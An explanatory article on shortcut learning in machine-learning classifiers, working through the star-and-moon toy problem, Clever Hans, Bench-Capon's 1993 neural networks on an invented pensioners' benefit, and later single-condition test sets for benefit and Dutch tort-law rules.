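# Shortcut learning: why high classification accuracy does not show that a model uses the intended rationale

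## Test accuracy, rationales and shortcuts

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model learns a decision rule that gives right answers on data like its training data but differs from the rule its designers intended. For example, a model may respond to the background of a photograph instead of the animal in it and still name the animal correctly almost every time. The usual test counts only right answers, so the shortcut can go unnoticed until the model is given pictures in which the animals appear against different backgrounds. Other names for the problem include spurious correlation, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that the research communities that use these names mostly cite their own members.

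### What accuracy counts

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into a fixed set of categories. It receives each case as a list of features, such as a benefit claimant's age and savings or the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and returns one category. The correct category is the case's label. In machine learning, developers assemble a training set of labelled cases, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model to bring its answers closer to the labels, so nobody writes the decision rule by hand.

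A model that only stored the training cases would match them perfectly, so developers hold some cases back for testing. They usually split the available data at random. Both parts then come from the same source in the same way, which makes the held-back part a same-distribution test set (often called "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed). Accuracy is the share of test cases on which the model's answer matches the label. Delzer and Bender point out that, with a random split, any accidental regularity in the training data will usually be in the test data as well.

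An accuracy figure means little unless we know what a classifier could score by ignoring the features. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) turns the Dutch civil code's articles on wrongful acts into a rule with ten yes-or-no features, which allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different cases. A duty to repair the damage exists in only 112 of these, so a classifier that always answers "no duty" is right in the other 912, or 89 per cent. On test sets in which half the cases carry a duty, the same classifier scores 50 per cent. A model with 90 per cent accuracy therefore beats it by one point on the full list of cases and by forty on a balanced set. The programming library scikit-learn includes a "dummy" classifier of this kind for comparison.

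### Rationales, intended rules and cues

Always answering "no duty" gives 912 correct decisions, but without a rationale for any of them. Steging and colleagues use "rationale" to mean the rule or body of knowledge that would justify a classification. In their Dutch example, the rationale consists of five conditions, including unlawfulness and imputability, and a court that finds a duty to pay must be able to point to them. Their work follows a 1993 experiment by Trevor Bench-Capon. His neural networks (models built from layers of simple connected units) scored above 98 per cent on fictional benefit claims without properly learning two of the six conditions for the benefit.

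The intended rule is the decision rule that the people who set the task want the model to use. In the legal examples, somebody can write this rule out in full. Nobody can do so for recognising objects in photographs, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives this as the reason for using machine learning on such problems. The training examples then have to stand in for the rule, and the choice of examples affects how close the model comes to it.

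Training examples often contain information that their makers did not intend to include. Photographers find camels mostly in deserts and cows mostly in pastures, so a model can often tell the two apart by the colour of the ground. Ground colour is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in a dataset without being part of what makes the label right. Statisticians use "spurious" more narrowly, for a correlation that is not causal. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) illustrates this narrower sense with the moon, whose phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so that the two are correlated although neither affects the other. A model that predicted tides from brightness might still do fairly well.

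Bell and Wang reviewed 65 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found that very few used a causal definition. Researchers instead judged a correlation by its relevance to the task, whether it held on new data, whether a person would use it, or the harm it might do. These standards can conflict. Night-time brightness doesn't cause tides, but it may keep predicting them because the moon affects both.

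A shortcut is a decision rule used by a model that scores well on data like the training data but differs from the intended rule and fails where the two disagree. It is distinct from a spurious cue, which is a property of the dataset and which a particular model may never pick up.

### Stars, moons and four classes of rule

Geirhos and colleagues built a toy problem to illustrate the definition. Each image shows a white star or a white moon. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are smaller and always at the top left or bottom right. A simple neural network with three fully connected layers learned to sort these images and did very well on new ones of the same kind. When the researchers tested it on images in which position no longer predicted the shape, its performance fell to random guessing. The network had learned to use position to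 classify the images and had ignored the shapes themselves.

They use this example to sort decision rules into four nested classes. The widest class holds every possible rule, including useless ones such as "star if there is any white pixel", which calls every image a star because moons contain white pixels too. The next class holds the rules that fit the training set. Within it is a smaller class of rules that also work on new images of the same kind, including at least three that sort by shape, by the number of white pixels, and by location. The innermost class is the intended solution, which also works on shifted test sets, whose cases are drawn differently from the training cases (often called "out-of-distribution" or "o.o.d."). In the table, a rule passes on a set of images if it gives the right answers for them.

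| Rule for answering "star" | Training images | New images of the same kind | Location no longer predicts shape | Size no longer predicts shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any white pixel | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Exact match with a stored training star | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Top right or bottom left | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Many white pixels | passes | passes | passes | fails |
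| Outline of a star | passes | passes | passes | passes |

A shifted test set reveals a shortcut only if it changes the cue the shortcut relies on. Moving the shapes breaks the location rule but not the pixel-counting rule, while changing their size does the reverse. Someone who tested only for the location rule could mistake a model that counts pixels for one that recognises stars.

Nothing in the training images favours shape over location. In *Shortcuts*, a plain-language account in The Gradient, three of the same researchers call both rules valid solutions under the training conditions and see no reason to expect a network to prefer the one people prefer. The rule a model learns also depends on its design. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have taken the location shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues write that the choice of intended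 rule is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", though most people shown the pictures would sort them by shape.

Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of a shortcut feature. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three definitions in use: a feature that fails when the data shift, a feature whose link with the label is not causal, or a feature that tiny deliberate changes to the input can disrupt. They propose their own measure, which compares two features using pairs of cases where the features conflict.

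Applied to the stars and moons, it works as follows. Take pairs of images with the same shape on different diagonals. For each pair, write 1 if the classifier gives both images the same answer and 0 if not, then subtract 1 if the two labels are the same and 0 if not. Call the average S(location). Do the same for pairs with different shapes on the same diagonal, and call that average S(shape). The shortcut bias towards location is

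(S(shape) − S(location)) / 2.

A classifier that uses only location makes different predictions for the two images in the first kind of pair, whose labels agree, so S(location) = 0 − 1 = −1. It makes the same prediction for both images in the second kind, whose labels differ, so S(shape) = 1 − 0 = 1. Its bias is 1, the maximum. A classifier that uses only shape scores 0 on both averages and has a bias of 0. Neither the training set nor a test set from the same distribution contains either kind of pair, because every star is on one diagonal and every moon is on the other. Computing the bias therefore requires making images that break this pattern.

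Psychologists call the same problem in animals unintended cue learning. Clever Hans was a German horse that seemed to read and calculate, tapping out its answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reports that the horse tapped the number on a card correctly in 98 per cent of trials when the questioner knew the number, but in 8 per cent when nobody present did. He found that it was reacting to a slight upward jerk of the questioner's head. Geirhos and colleagues also describe laboratory rats that seemed to tell the colours of a maze apart but were smelling the paint, though their only source is a personal communication from another researcher.

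### Overfitting, memorised answers and honest errors

A model can do badly, or suspiciously well, for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. The most familiar is overfitting. An overfitted model has learned peculiarities of the individual training cases, like the rule in the table that matches stored images, so it scores high on the training set and low on the test set. An ordinary test is designed to detect overfitting, but it does not detect the location rule, which scores equally well on both sets.

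Memorising test answers is a different fault, which arises when the training data includes test questions. Language models are especially prone to it because they train on so much public text. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks taken from public code repositories, was a standard measure of programming ability until OpenAI, the company behind it, stopped using it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that all the leading models OpenAI probed could reproduce the original human repair, or exact details of the task text, for at least some tasks. However, a model can memorise a test item without scoring higher. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews experiments that distinguish memorising test items from exploiting them to score higher. In one of these experiments, exploitation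 increased with model size and the number of repetitions.

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured how much accuracy models gain from seeing relevant facts in training. He wrote programming tasks with four possible answers, where the right one depended on a private fact that the task did not reveal. He then trained two versions of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks. Models scored about 25 per cent, which is chance, without the relevant fact, and 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points higher when they had seen it in training, depending on the model and the type of task. Rewording the tasks left the gain almost unchanged, at 3.2 to 10.3 points, so a reworded question is a weak check for memorisation. Fresh questions are a better check, because the model cannot have memorised their answers. A shortcut, however, keeps working on fresh questions as long as the cue accompanies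 the label.

A model can also follow the intended rule, or something close to it, and still get a hard case wrong, such as a star so blurred that its points have vanished. These errors should occur on cases that are difficult under the intended rule, regardless of the cue, while errors from a shortcut are concentrated where the cue and the rule disagree. Some apparent errors are caused by defects in the test. When OpenAI had engineers examine 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models did not reliably solve, they found serious defects in 59.4 per cent, and many of the automatic checks rejected repairs that worked.

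The formal measure does not make this distinction. Li and colleagues prove that, where a fully correct feature exists, any classifier with accuracy strictly between 0 and 100 per cent has some shortcut feature relative to it. The result is less alarming than it sounds, because their definition of a feature is very broad. If a classifier makes a few mistakes and gives both answers at least some of the time, its own output counts as a shortcut feature. For practical purposes, a shortcut has to involve a cue that somebody can name and vary.

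Mistakes that look like failures of the intended rationale can also come from a shortcut. The horse Clever Hans was sometimes wrong by a single tap, which looked like a slip in counting. Pfungst traced these errors to the timing of the questioner's head movement. The horse gave one tap too many if the head moved a little late, and one too few if it moved early. When Pfungst asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but deliberately stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, the horse tapped 14.

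## Bench-Capon's 1993 experiment

In the early 1990s, some researchers who wanted computers to decide legal cases turned to neural networks, because a network can learn from past decisions without anyone first analysing the law. In *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, Bench-Capon (1993) trained three networks to award an invented benefit to pensioners. All three gave the right answer in about 99 per cent of test cases, although two of them did not use the claimant's age.

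Bench-Capon had worked for six years in the policy and computer branches of Britain's Department of Health and Social Security (Atkinson, *Obituary*, 2024). In his 1993 paper, he asked whether a network can classify legal cases successfully, whether examining it can uncover an acceptable rationale, and whether anyone can derive the rules of the subject from it.

### Open texture

A legal concept is open-textured if the law does not specify precisely when it applies and leaves the courts to decide case by case. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) discusses the best-known example, an imaginary rule that bans vehicles from a park. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used it to argue that every rule has a core of clear applications and a "penumbra" of uncertain ones. A car is plainly a vehicle, but people can argue about a bicycle or a toy car.

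Hart concluded that deduction cannot settle cases in the penumbra. In *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems*, Bench-Capon and Visser explain why this troubled people who built legal software, most of which worked by deduction from written rules. Some builders restricted their programs to easy cases. Others made the user answer every open-textured question and let the program work out the consequences. Both approaches left out much of what lawyers do.

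Training a neural network requires only a collection of decided cases. In the purest version of this approach, nobody has to understand the subject. The developer supplies every available fact about each case and lets training find the relevant ones. Critics objected that a network's answers come without reasons. Bench-Capon thought this mattered little in speech or image recognition, where a correct answer is justification enough, but a great deal in law. Defenders replied that one could find the rationale by examining the network's weights, the adjustable numbers on the connections between its units, and Bench-Capon set out to test that claim.

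### An invented benefit with six conditions

Bench-Capon invented a benefit that helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a spouse in hospital. He did this instead of using real law because he needed to know the right rationale to judge whether a network had found it. It also let him generate as many cases as he liked, with whatever properties he chose. The drawback is that the benefit's sharp conditions are not open-textured. They seem so only to someone who, like the network, sees the decisions without knowing the conditions. He reports that similar experiments with blurred conditions gave broadly identical results, but gives no figures for them.

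A claimant must satisfy all six conditions. The table lists them in order of expected difficulty, easiest first. The order comes from *Arguments, rules and cases in law* (Steging, Renooij and colleagues, 2023), which Bench-Capon co-wrote and which gives a later description of the data.

| Condition | Inputs | Form |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant is the patient's spouse | 1 | Must be true |
| The claimant is absent from the UK | 1 | Must be false |
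| Capital is no more than £3,000 | 1 | Threshold |
| Contributions paid in four of the last five years | 5 | Any four of five |
| Pensionable age: 60 for women, 65 for men | 2 | Threshold that depends on sex |
| Hospital within 50 miles for an in-patient, beyond 50 for an out-patient | 2 | Threshold whose direction depends on patient status |

In the last two conditions, the effect of one input depends on another. Sex matters only for claimants between 60 and 65. A distance of 70 miles disqualifies someone visiting an in-patient and qualifies someone visiting an out-patient, so distance alone does not help predict eligibility.

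Each case had 64 inputs. The six conditions use 12 of them, and the other 52 are "noise" inputs with no bearing on the decision, which Bench-Capon added to see whether irrelevant facts would impair learning.

Bench-Capon's training set contained 2,400 cases. Half were eligible, with values drawn at random from the ranges that satisfied the conditions. The other 1,200 fell into six groups of 200, and the program made each group fail a different condition. It left the remaining conditions to chance, so a claimant made too young might also be too rich or absent from the country. Možina, Žabkar and colleagues reused the data with Bench-Capon in *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law* (2006), which says that the program decided separately and at random whether a case satisfied each remaining condition. If the odds were even, an ineligible claimant would fail the chosen condition and,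 on average, two and a half of the other five.

The three networks had one, two and three hidden layers, which are the layers of units between the inputs and the output. The first had 12 hidden units, the second had layers of 24 and 6, and the third had layers of 24, 10 and 3. Each had a single output unit, meant to give 1 for an entitled claimant and 0 for anyone else. Bench-Capon trained them by back-propagation, which starts with random weights and adjusts them. According to Hunter (1996), in *Commercialising Legal Neural Networks*, this typically takes thousands of passes through the whole training set.

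### Scores near 99 per cent

Bench-Capon tested the networks on 2,000 new cases from the same program, so the test cases had the same distribution as the training cases. The network with one hidden layer scored 99.25 per cent (15 mistakes), the one with two scored 98.90 per cent (22 mistakes) and the one with three scored 98.75 per cent (25 mistakes). He thought this performance might be acceptable even in a legal application.

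He then tested how the networks used age. He built cases that satisfied every condition except possibly the one on pensionable age, and varied the age from 0 to 100 in steps of five for both men and women. In this single-condition test set, the pensionable-age condition alone decides the correct answer. A network that followed the intended rule would output a value near 0 for women under 60 and men under 65, and near 1 above those ages.

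The networks with one and two hidden layers gave an output close to 1 at almost every age, for both sexes, so a child who met the other five conditions would have qualified for a pensioner's benefit. Only the network with three hidden layers responded to age and sex, but it accepted claimants who were far too young and set the qualifying ages for men and women 15 years apart instead of five. It also had the lowest score, though it made only three more mistakes than the next network, so the ranking means little. The scores did not show that it was the only network to use age.

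In all three networks, the output stayed close to 1 at every distance for both in-patients and out-patients, as if the condition on distance and patient status were always satisfied.

### How four conditions can give 99 per cent

Bench-Capon explained the scores by counting the failing cases. A network that applies only the spouse condition and ignores the other five correctly rejects the 200 claimants whom the program made fail that condition. Half of the other 1,000 ineligible claimants also happen not to be spouses, so the network rejects another 500, for a total of 700 of the 1,200.

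A network that applies two conditions catches the 400 cases designed to fail them. Of the other 800, the first condition catches 400 by luck, and the second catches half of the 400 that are left. The total is 400 + 400 + 200 = 1,000. The same steps give

- for three conditions, 600 + 300 + 150 + 75 = 1,125;
- for four conditions, 800 + 200 + 100 + 50 + 25 = 1,175.

In general, let there be n conditions, of which the network applies k. An ineligible case escapes detection only if the program aimed it at one of the n − k conditions that the network ignores, and if it also happens to satisfy all k of the others. Therefore

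share missed = ((n − k)/n) × (1/2)^k.

With n = 6 and k = 4, the network wrongly accepts 2/6 × 1/16 = 1/48 of ineligible claimants, or 25 in 1,200. It correctly accepts all 1,200 eligible claimants, so it makes 25 errors in 2,400 cases. Its accuracy is 98.96 per cent, very close to the scores of the actual networks. Adding the fifth and sixth conditions could raise accuracy by only about one percentage point.

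The factor of one half depends on how the program fills in the other conditions. If it drew each input at random from its full range, some conditions would fail more often than not. For example, if a coin flip decided whether each of five contributions was paid, at least four would be paid in only 6 of the 32 possible combinations. Steging and colleagues drew the values this way in their 2021 replication and give an average of 4.1 failed conditions per ineligible case, compared with 3.5 under even odds. More failures per case make it even easier for a model to score well using only a few conditions.

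Bench-Capon tested his explanation on data in which each failing case failed only one condition, so a network could no longer be right by luck. The networks' scores fell to 72.25 per cent with one hidden layer, 76.67 with two and 74.33 with three.

He did not work out how many learned conditions these scores imply, but the calculation is short. Suppose that half the cases are eligible and that the other half divide evenly among the six conditions. Each condition then accounts for one-twelfth of the set. A network that fully applies k conditions, and ignores the rest, has an accuracy of

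1/2 + k/12.

| Conditions applied | Failing cases caught, out of 1,200, in the original kind of data | Accuracy on that data | Accuracy when each failing case fails only one condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 700 | 79.2% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 91.7% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 1,125 | 96.9% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 1,175 | 99.0% | 83.3% |
| 5 | about 1,194 | 99.7% | 91.7% |
| 6 | 1,200 | 100% | 100% |

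The three scores correspond to 2.7, 3.2 and 2.9 conditions, or about three. However, three conditions would give only 96.9 per cent on the first test, and the networks did about two points better. Partial learning may explain the difference. A network adds up weighted inputs, so one failed condition may lower the output too little for a rejection, while two together lower it enough. Most failing cases in the original data fail several conditions.

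The estimate also assumes that half the cases in the second test set were eligible, which Bench-Capon does not state. If the set held only failing cases, the formula would be k/6 and the scores would correspond to between four and five conditions. However, he later describes it as a set in which "all failing cases" failed a single condition, which suggests that it also held eligible cases. The 2021 replication produced similar scores on a set that was half eligible.

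### Readable rules with the same gaps

A method other than neural networks also missed conditions. Možina and colleagues gave 70 per cent of the 2,400 cases to CN2, a program that learns readable if-then rules, and kept the rest for testing. CN2 produced six rules and scored 99 per cent on both parts. Five of the rules were right or very nearly so, but the sixth wrongly denied the benefit to anyone over 89. CN2 missed both distance rules and nine of the ten rules needed to cover every pair of unpaid contributions.

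They also found that a learner could classify the data correctly without using sex, because every man between 60 and 65 also failed some other condition. A training set of this size will usually contain no man who fails only because the pension age for men is 65 instead of 60. About 100 of the cases designed to fail on age are men. If their ages are spread evenly below 65, about eight of them are 60 or over, and each has a one in 32 chance of satisfying the other five conditions.

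An expert then explained a few of the cases the program kept getting wrong, and an extended version of CN2 used these explanations as constraints on its rules. It found both distance rules, with a slightly inaccurate threshold, and dropped the rule about people over 89. Test accuracy rose only from 99 to 99.8 per cent, though the rules were now much closer to the real ones. Možina and colleagues note that the incomplete rules would make systematic errors, and so would discriminate against particular groups of people.

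### Training on cases that fail one condition

Bench-Capon next changed the training data. He kept 1,200 eligible cases, but each of the 1,200 ineligible ones now failed only one condition, with 200 cases for each of the six conditions. A network could no longer use excess capital to reject a claimant who was too young.

The network with three hidden layers did not converge, meaning its outputs never came close enough to the right answers during training. It never got much above 80 per cent. The other two networks converged, and Bench-Capon tested them on both kinds of data.

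| Network and training data | Original test data | Test data with single failures |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, original training | 99.25% | 72.25% |
| One hidden layer, single-failure training | 99.25% | 97.91% |
| Two hidden layers, original training | 98.90% | 76.67% |
| Two hidden layers, single-failure training | 99.00% | 98.08% |

The new training made no difference to one network on the original test and corrected two mistakes in 2,000 for the other. It raised the scores on the single-failure test by more than 21 points.

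When Bench-Capon varied age again, the output now rose steeply from 0 to 1, and the gap between men and women was the correct five years. However, women qualified at 45 and men at 50, both 15 years too early, and he gives no reason for this. Distance now mattered too, in opposite directions for in-patients and out-patients. The curve was almost exact for in-patients, but out-patients' visitors qualified at 40 miles instead of 50. He called the new rationale "much more acceptable, if still imperfect".

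Even a single-failure test set can largely miss the error in the age threshold. If the ages of those who are too young are spread evenly, about a quarter of them fall in the 15 years just below pension age. In a balanced set of 2,400 cases, 200 fail on age, so the error affects about 48 cases, or 2 per cent of the total. The two networks got about 2 per cent of the single-failure test wrong. A network could therefore score 98 per cent and still award a pensioner's benefit to men of 50. Bench-Capon found the error only because he had plotted the output against age.

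### Reading rules from an inverted network

Bench-Capon's last question was whether anyone could derive the rules from a network. To test this, he trained a network on the data with the outcome as the input and the 64 facts about the claimant as the outputs. Given the outcome "entitled", the network produced a number between 0 and 1 for each fact. A fact with no connection to entitlement should come out at about 0.5, and most did. He ranked the facts by their distance from 0.5, and the twelve furthest away included ten of the twelve relevant ones.

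| Fact | Output for "entitled" |
|---|---|
| Spouse | 0.995 |
| Absent from the UK | 0.016 |
| Contributions, five separate years | 0.797 to 0.920 |
| Capital | 0.118 |
| Age | 0.779 |
| Two noise inputs | 0.776 and 0.720 |
| Sex (male = 1, female = 0) | 0.354 |
| In-patient status | 0.409 |
| Distance | 0.56 |

Two irrelevant inputs ranked above sex. In the version of the data that Možina and colleagues describe, these inputs are named "registered" and "score", which sound relevant enough to mislead someone who did not know the rule. Distance and in-patient status were not in the top twelve.

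Their absence follows from the method. A network given only the outcome can do no better than return the average of each fact among entitled claimants. All entitled claimants are spouses, so the output for that fact is close to 1. The contribution rule allows six patterns: all five years paid, or any one of them unpaid. If these patterns are equally common, each year is paid in five cases out of six, or 0.83, and the network's five outputs are around this value. Entitled claimants include visitors of in-patients who live nearby and visitors of out-patients who live far away. Their distances average out to the middle of the range, so the average does not reflect the condition that links distance to patient status.

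This list is also difficult to use as evidence of a rationale because the inverted network was trained separately from the networks that decided the cases. Its outputs reflect the training data, which those networks may use differently. For example, age has a fairly high value in the list, although two of the three original networks ignored it.

Bench-Capon found the list encouraging as a guide to which facts matter, but not to how they matter. One can find a simple threshold, such as the one for capital, by varying the input and plotting the result, but to find how facts combine, one first has to guess which ones belong together. Other published techniques he tried did not reveal these connections either. The raw weights of the retrained networks did not show that sex was more important than some of the noise inputs, and he could see its effect only because he already knew that it should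 change the age threshold. He concluded that a network might help someone test and refine a hypothesis about the rules, but was less useful for forming one.

### Bench-Capon's conclusions

Bench-Capon wrote that his arithmetic "proves little", because it depends on how failures are distributed in the data and perhaps on the particular networks. With different data, the same kind of network had learned a much better rationale. He expected networks to learn conditions more accurately when the training set contains more cases near the boundaries of those conditions.

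Real claims might resemble the second training set more than the first. People tend not to apply for a benefit they have no chance of getting, so rejected claimants would mostly fail one or two conditions, and narrowly. A network trained on such claims would be more likely to learn all six conditions. Bench-Capon found this argument plausible but not conclusive, because it holds only if claimants have some understanding of the conditions.

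Hunter objected to training legal networks on hypothetical cases, and cited Bench-Capon's experiment as one that relied on them entirely. To produce such cases, a developer must first write down a rule. The network then learns at best to imitate that rule, which a conventional rule-based program could apply while also giving reasons. The objection is sensible for Hunter's readers, who wanted to predict what judges would do. It is weaker against Bench-Capon, who needed a known rule to see what the networks had missed. It does limit what his result shows about open texture, however, because every case he generated had a definite answer, and real cases in the penumbra do not.

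He was also wary of assuming that the success of networks in recognising speech and handwriting would carry over to law. The inputs in those problems are all of one kind and contribute in broadly similar ways, whereas legal conditions mix numbers with yes-or-no facts, and one fact can cancel or reverse the effect of another, as patient status reverses the effect of distance.

Bench-Capon's main conclusion was that good performance does not prove that the rationale is sound, and that judging the rationale requires independent knowledge of the subject. Someone who did not already know the rule could not have told that it had more conditions than the four the networks seemed to use. The remedy requires the same knowledge, because nobody can generate cases that fail exactly one condition without knowing the conditions. This removes much of the original appeal of neural networks, which was that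 they would not need an expert. A developer who had only a set of decided cases would not know which of the two training sets it resembled. Test scores would not help, because the networks that converged scored about 98 per cent or more on test data of the kind they had trained on.

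## Test sets that isolate one condition

Bench-Capon tested his networks on cases in which the age condition alone decided the answer, and found that they ignored age. In 2021, Steging and colleagues turned this idea into a general procedure. They compare it to unit testing, in which programmers check one component of a program at a time, using inputs with known correct results.

### The procedure

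The procedure needs a trained model and a written rule whose conditions must all hold. It uses only the model's answers, so it works for any kind of classifier.

1. Measure the model's accuracy on a same-distribution test set, and continue only if it is high enough for the intended use.
2. Choose the conditions to examine and build a single-condition test set for each. Vary the features that belong to the condition, and give the other features values that satisfy the rest of the rule.
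3. Score the model on each set. If the condition involves a number, such as an age or a distance, plot the model's output against that number as well.
4. If the model does badly on a condition, retrain it on cases designed to teach that condition, and test it again.

Steging and colleagues suggested the retraining in 2021 and made it a formal step in 2023.

In the benefit problem, a test case for the age condition might be a 40-year-old woman who is the patient's spouse, lives in the UK, has £1,000 in savings, has paid five contributions, and is visiting an in-patient ten miles away. Only her age disqualifies her, so a network that accepts her has not learned the age condition correctly. A contrast set is a related design made by slightly editing an existing test case.

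The result is one score for each condition. Like any accuracy figure, each score has to be compared with the accuracy of giving the same answer to every item in that set.

### The benefit experiment repeated

Steging and colleagues first applied the procedure to Bench-Capon's invented benefit. They used networks with the same numbers of hidden layers and units as his, but trained them with modern software. To check whether a shortage of data had caused his results, they used training sets of 50,000 cases as well as 2,400. For each combination, they generated new data and trained new networks 50 times, then averaged the scores.

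The test set for age and sex had 40,000 cases, 1,000 for each combination of sex and five-year age step. The test set for patient status and distance also had 40,000. The table gives the average accuracies that Steging and colleagues report for the networks with one hidden layer. "Ordinary" cases may fail several conditions at once, while "single-failure" cases fail only one.

| Training data | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age and sex | Patient status and distance |
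|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary cases | 98.97% | 72.39% | 52.14% | 50.05% |
| 50,000 ordinary cases | 99.80% | 80.98% | 60.22% | 64.44% |
| 2,400 single-failure cases | 96.13% | 90.51% | 86.40% | 85.77% |
| 50,000 single-failure cases | 99.64% | 98.53% | 98.51% | 97.17% |
| Best constant answer | 50% | 50% | 57.5% | 50% |

In the age and sex test, 57.5 per cent of the claimants are too young, so refusing everyone would score higher than the networks in the first row. Accepting everyone would score 42.5 per cent. If the networks accepted all the claimants of pensionable age, a score of 52.14 per cent means they refused only about 17 per cent of those who were too young. In the distance test, they accepted almost everyone.

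The ordinary test could hardly have revealed this. Its data come from a program that draws capital evenly between £0 and £10,000 and decides each yes-or-no fact by a coin flip. A random claimant therefore has paid enough contributions with probability 6/32 = 0.1875, is a spouse with probability 0.5, is in the UK with probability 0.5, and has little enough capital with probability 0.3. The chance of meeting all four conditions is

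0.1875 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.0141.

A network that applies these four conditions perfectly but ignores age, sex, patient status and distance can go wrong only on claimants whom the program made fail on age or distance. These claimants make up a third of the ineligible cases and a sixth of all cases, and 98.59 per cent of them also fail one of the four conditions the network applies. The network therefore gets 1/6 × 0.0141 = 0.23 per cent of all cases wrong and scores 99.77 per cent. The networks trained on 50,000 ordinary cases scored 99.80 per cent. Bench-Capon, assuming even odds, had estimated a score of 98.96 per cent for the same omission, so the shortcut reduces accuracy even less than he thought.

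The calculation also helps explain why extra data did so little. Among 2,400 ordinary training cases, only about six are ineligible claimants who meet the four conditions other than age and distance, so that a network must use age or distance to refuse them. Among 50,000 ordinary cases, there are about 117. A set of 2,400 single-failure cases contains 400, and networks trained on it learned both conditions much better than networks trained on 50,000 ordinary cases.

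Retraining with the smaller training set lowered accuracy on the ordinary test from 98.97 to 96.13 per cent, so a developer who chose between the two networks by ordinary accuracy would keep the one that ignores distance. With 50,000 training cases, accuracy fell by only 0.16 points. Results for small training sets also varied between runs. Networks with three hidden layers, trained on 2,400 single-failure cases, averaged 74.57 per cent on the distance test with a standard deviation of 12.8 points, so testing one trained network gives little information about how another would perform.

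The networks could largely learn the two conditions from ordinary data once the problem was simpler. Steging and colleagues removed the other four conditions and the 52 noise inputs, then trained on 50,000 ordinary cases. Networks with one hidden layer now scored 99.68 per cent on age and sex and 97.75 per cent on distance. Ignoring the distance condition would lower a network's score on the ordinary test by almost ten points in this simpler problem, but by less than a twentieth of a point in the full problem if the network had learned the other five conditions. The experiment removed the conditions and the noise inputs together, so removing the noise may also have helped.

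### What a score for one condition can hide

A high score on a single-condition test set does not mean that the model has learned every part of the condition. The ages in the test set are all multiples of five. A network that ignored sex and accepted everyone from the age of 60 would be wrong only about men aged 60, one of the 40 combinations of age and sex, and would score 97.5 per cent. A network that accepted women from 56 and men from 61 would make no mistakes.

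Networks with three hidden layers, trained on 50,000 single-failure cases, averaged 96.72 per cent on this test, slightly below the score a network would get by ignoring sex. They did use sex, however, because their average output changes from refusal to acceptance at age 60 for women and 65 for men. Bench-Capon's retrained networks had put both thresholds 15 years too low. For distance, the output changes at the correct 50 miles, even with only 2,400 training cases.

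Steging and colleagues built test sets only for the two conditions that Bench-Capon had singled out, but their figures suggest that the networks had trouble with at least one more. Networks with one hidden layer, trained on 50,000 ordinary cases, wrongly accepted about 38 per cent of the ineligible claimants in the single-failure test, the same rate as if they had ignored 2.3 of the six conditions. Their scores on age and distance account for about 1.4 of these. The remaining errors are equivalent to ignoring nearly one more condition among the four that had no separate test.

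A model could plausibly miss the contribution rule. In their 2023 description of the data, Steging and colleagues mention HeRo, a program that learns rules with exceptions. It reached high accuracy on the benefit data with rules that never referred to contributions. Different learning methods can miss different conditions, so a test set built around one model's known weakness may not reveal another model's weakness.

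### Dutch tort law

The rule for the benefit is fictional, so Steging and colleagues also tested a real one, from the articles of the Dutch civil code on wrongful acts. Someone who commits an unlawful act must repair the damage only if the act can be imputed to them. An act is imputable if it resulted from their fault, or from a cause for which they are answerable by law or by common opinion. These three grounds are yes-or-no features, which gives eight combinations. The act is imputable in all of them except the one where all three grounds are absent.

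The test set for imputability combines these eight possibilities with the 16 ways of satisfying the rest of the rule, which gives 128 cases. A duty to pay exists in 112 of them. Steging and colleagues trained networks on 500 cases, half of them with a duty to pay, and again averaged the results of 50 runs.

| Hidden layers | Ordinary test | Imputability test | Non-imputable cases wrong, out of 16 |
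|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.45% | 91.22% | about 11 |
| Two | 99.03% | 94.38% | about 7 |
| Three | 98.23% | 91.45% | about 11 |
| Always "duty" | 50% | 87.5% | 16 |

A program that always finds a duty to pay would score 87.5 per cent on this set without considering imputability, so a score of 91 per cent is only slightly better. The last column is calculated from the accuracies, assuming that the networks were right about every imputable case, as their average outputs indicate. On that assumption, the networks with one and three hidden layers wrongly found a duty to pay in about 70 per cent of the cases where the act could not be imputed to the person. Steging and colleagues give a figure of 87.5 per cent for the network with three layers, based on its average output for these cases, but that would mean an accuracy of 89 per cent instead of the 91.45 per cent they report.

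The Matthews correlation coefficient makes the weakness easier to see because it takes the mix of answers into account, comparing the right and wrong answers of both kinds. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0 for one whose answers are unrelated to the labels. In the seminar talk *Responsible AI*, Steging gives a coefficient of 0.26 for the networks that scored 91.45 per cent.

Neglecting imputability only slightly lowered the networks' scores on the ordinary test. Of the 912 possible cases without a duty, only 16 fail on imputability alone, so a network that ignored it and applied the rest of the rule would score 99.1 per cent on a balanced test. The training set would contain about four cases that fail on imputability alone. Unlawfulness alone decides 56 of the 912, and ignoring it would lower the score by about three points. The networks learned unlawfulness better than imputability,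 wrongly finding a duty in roughly 13 to 22 per cent of the lawful cases in the test set for unlawfulness.

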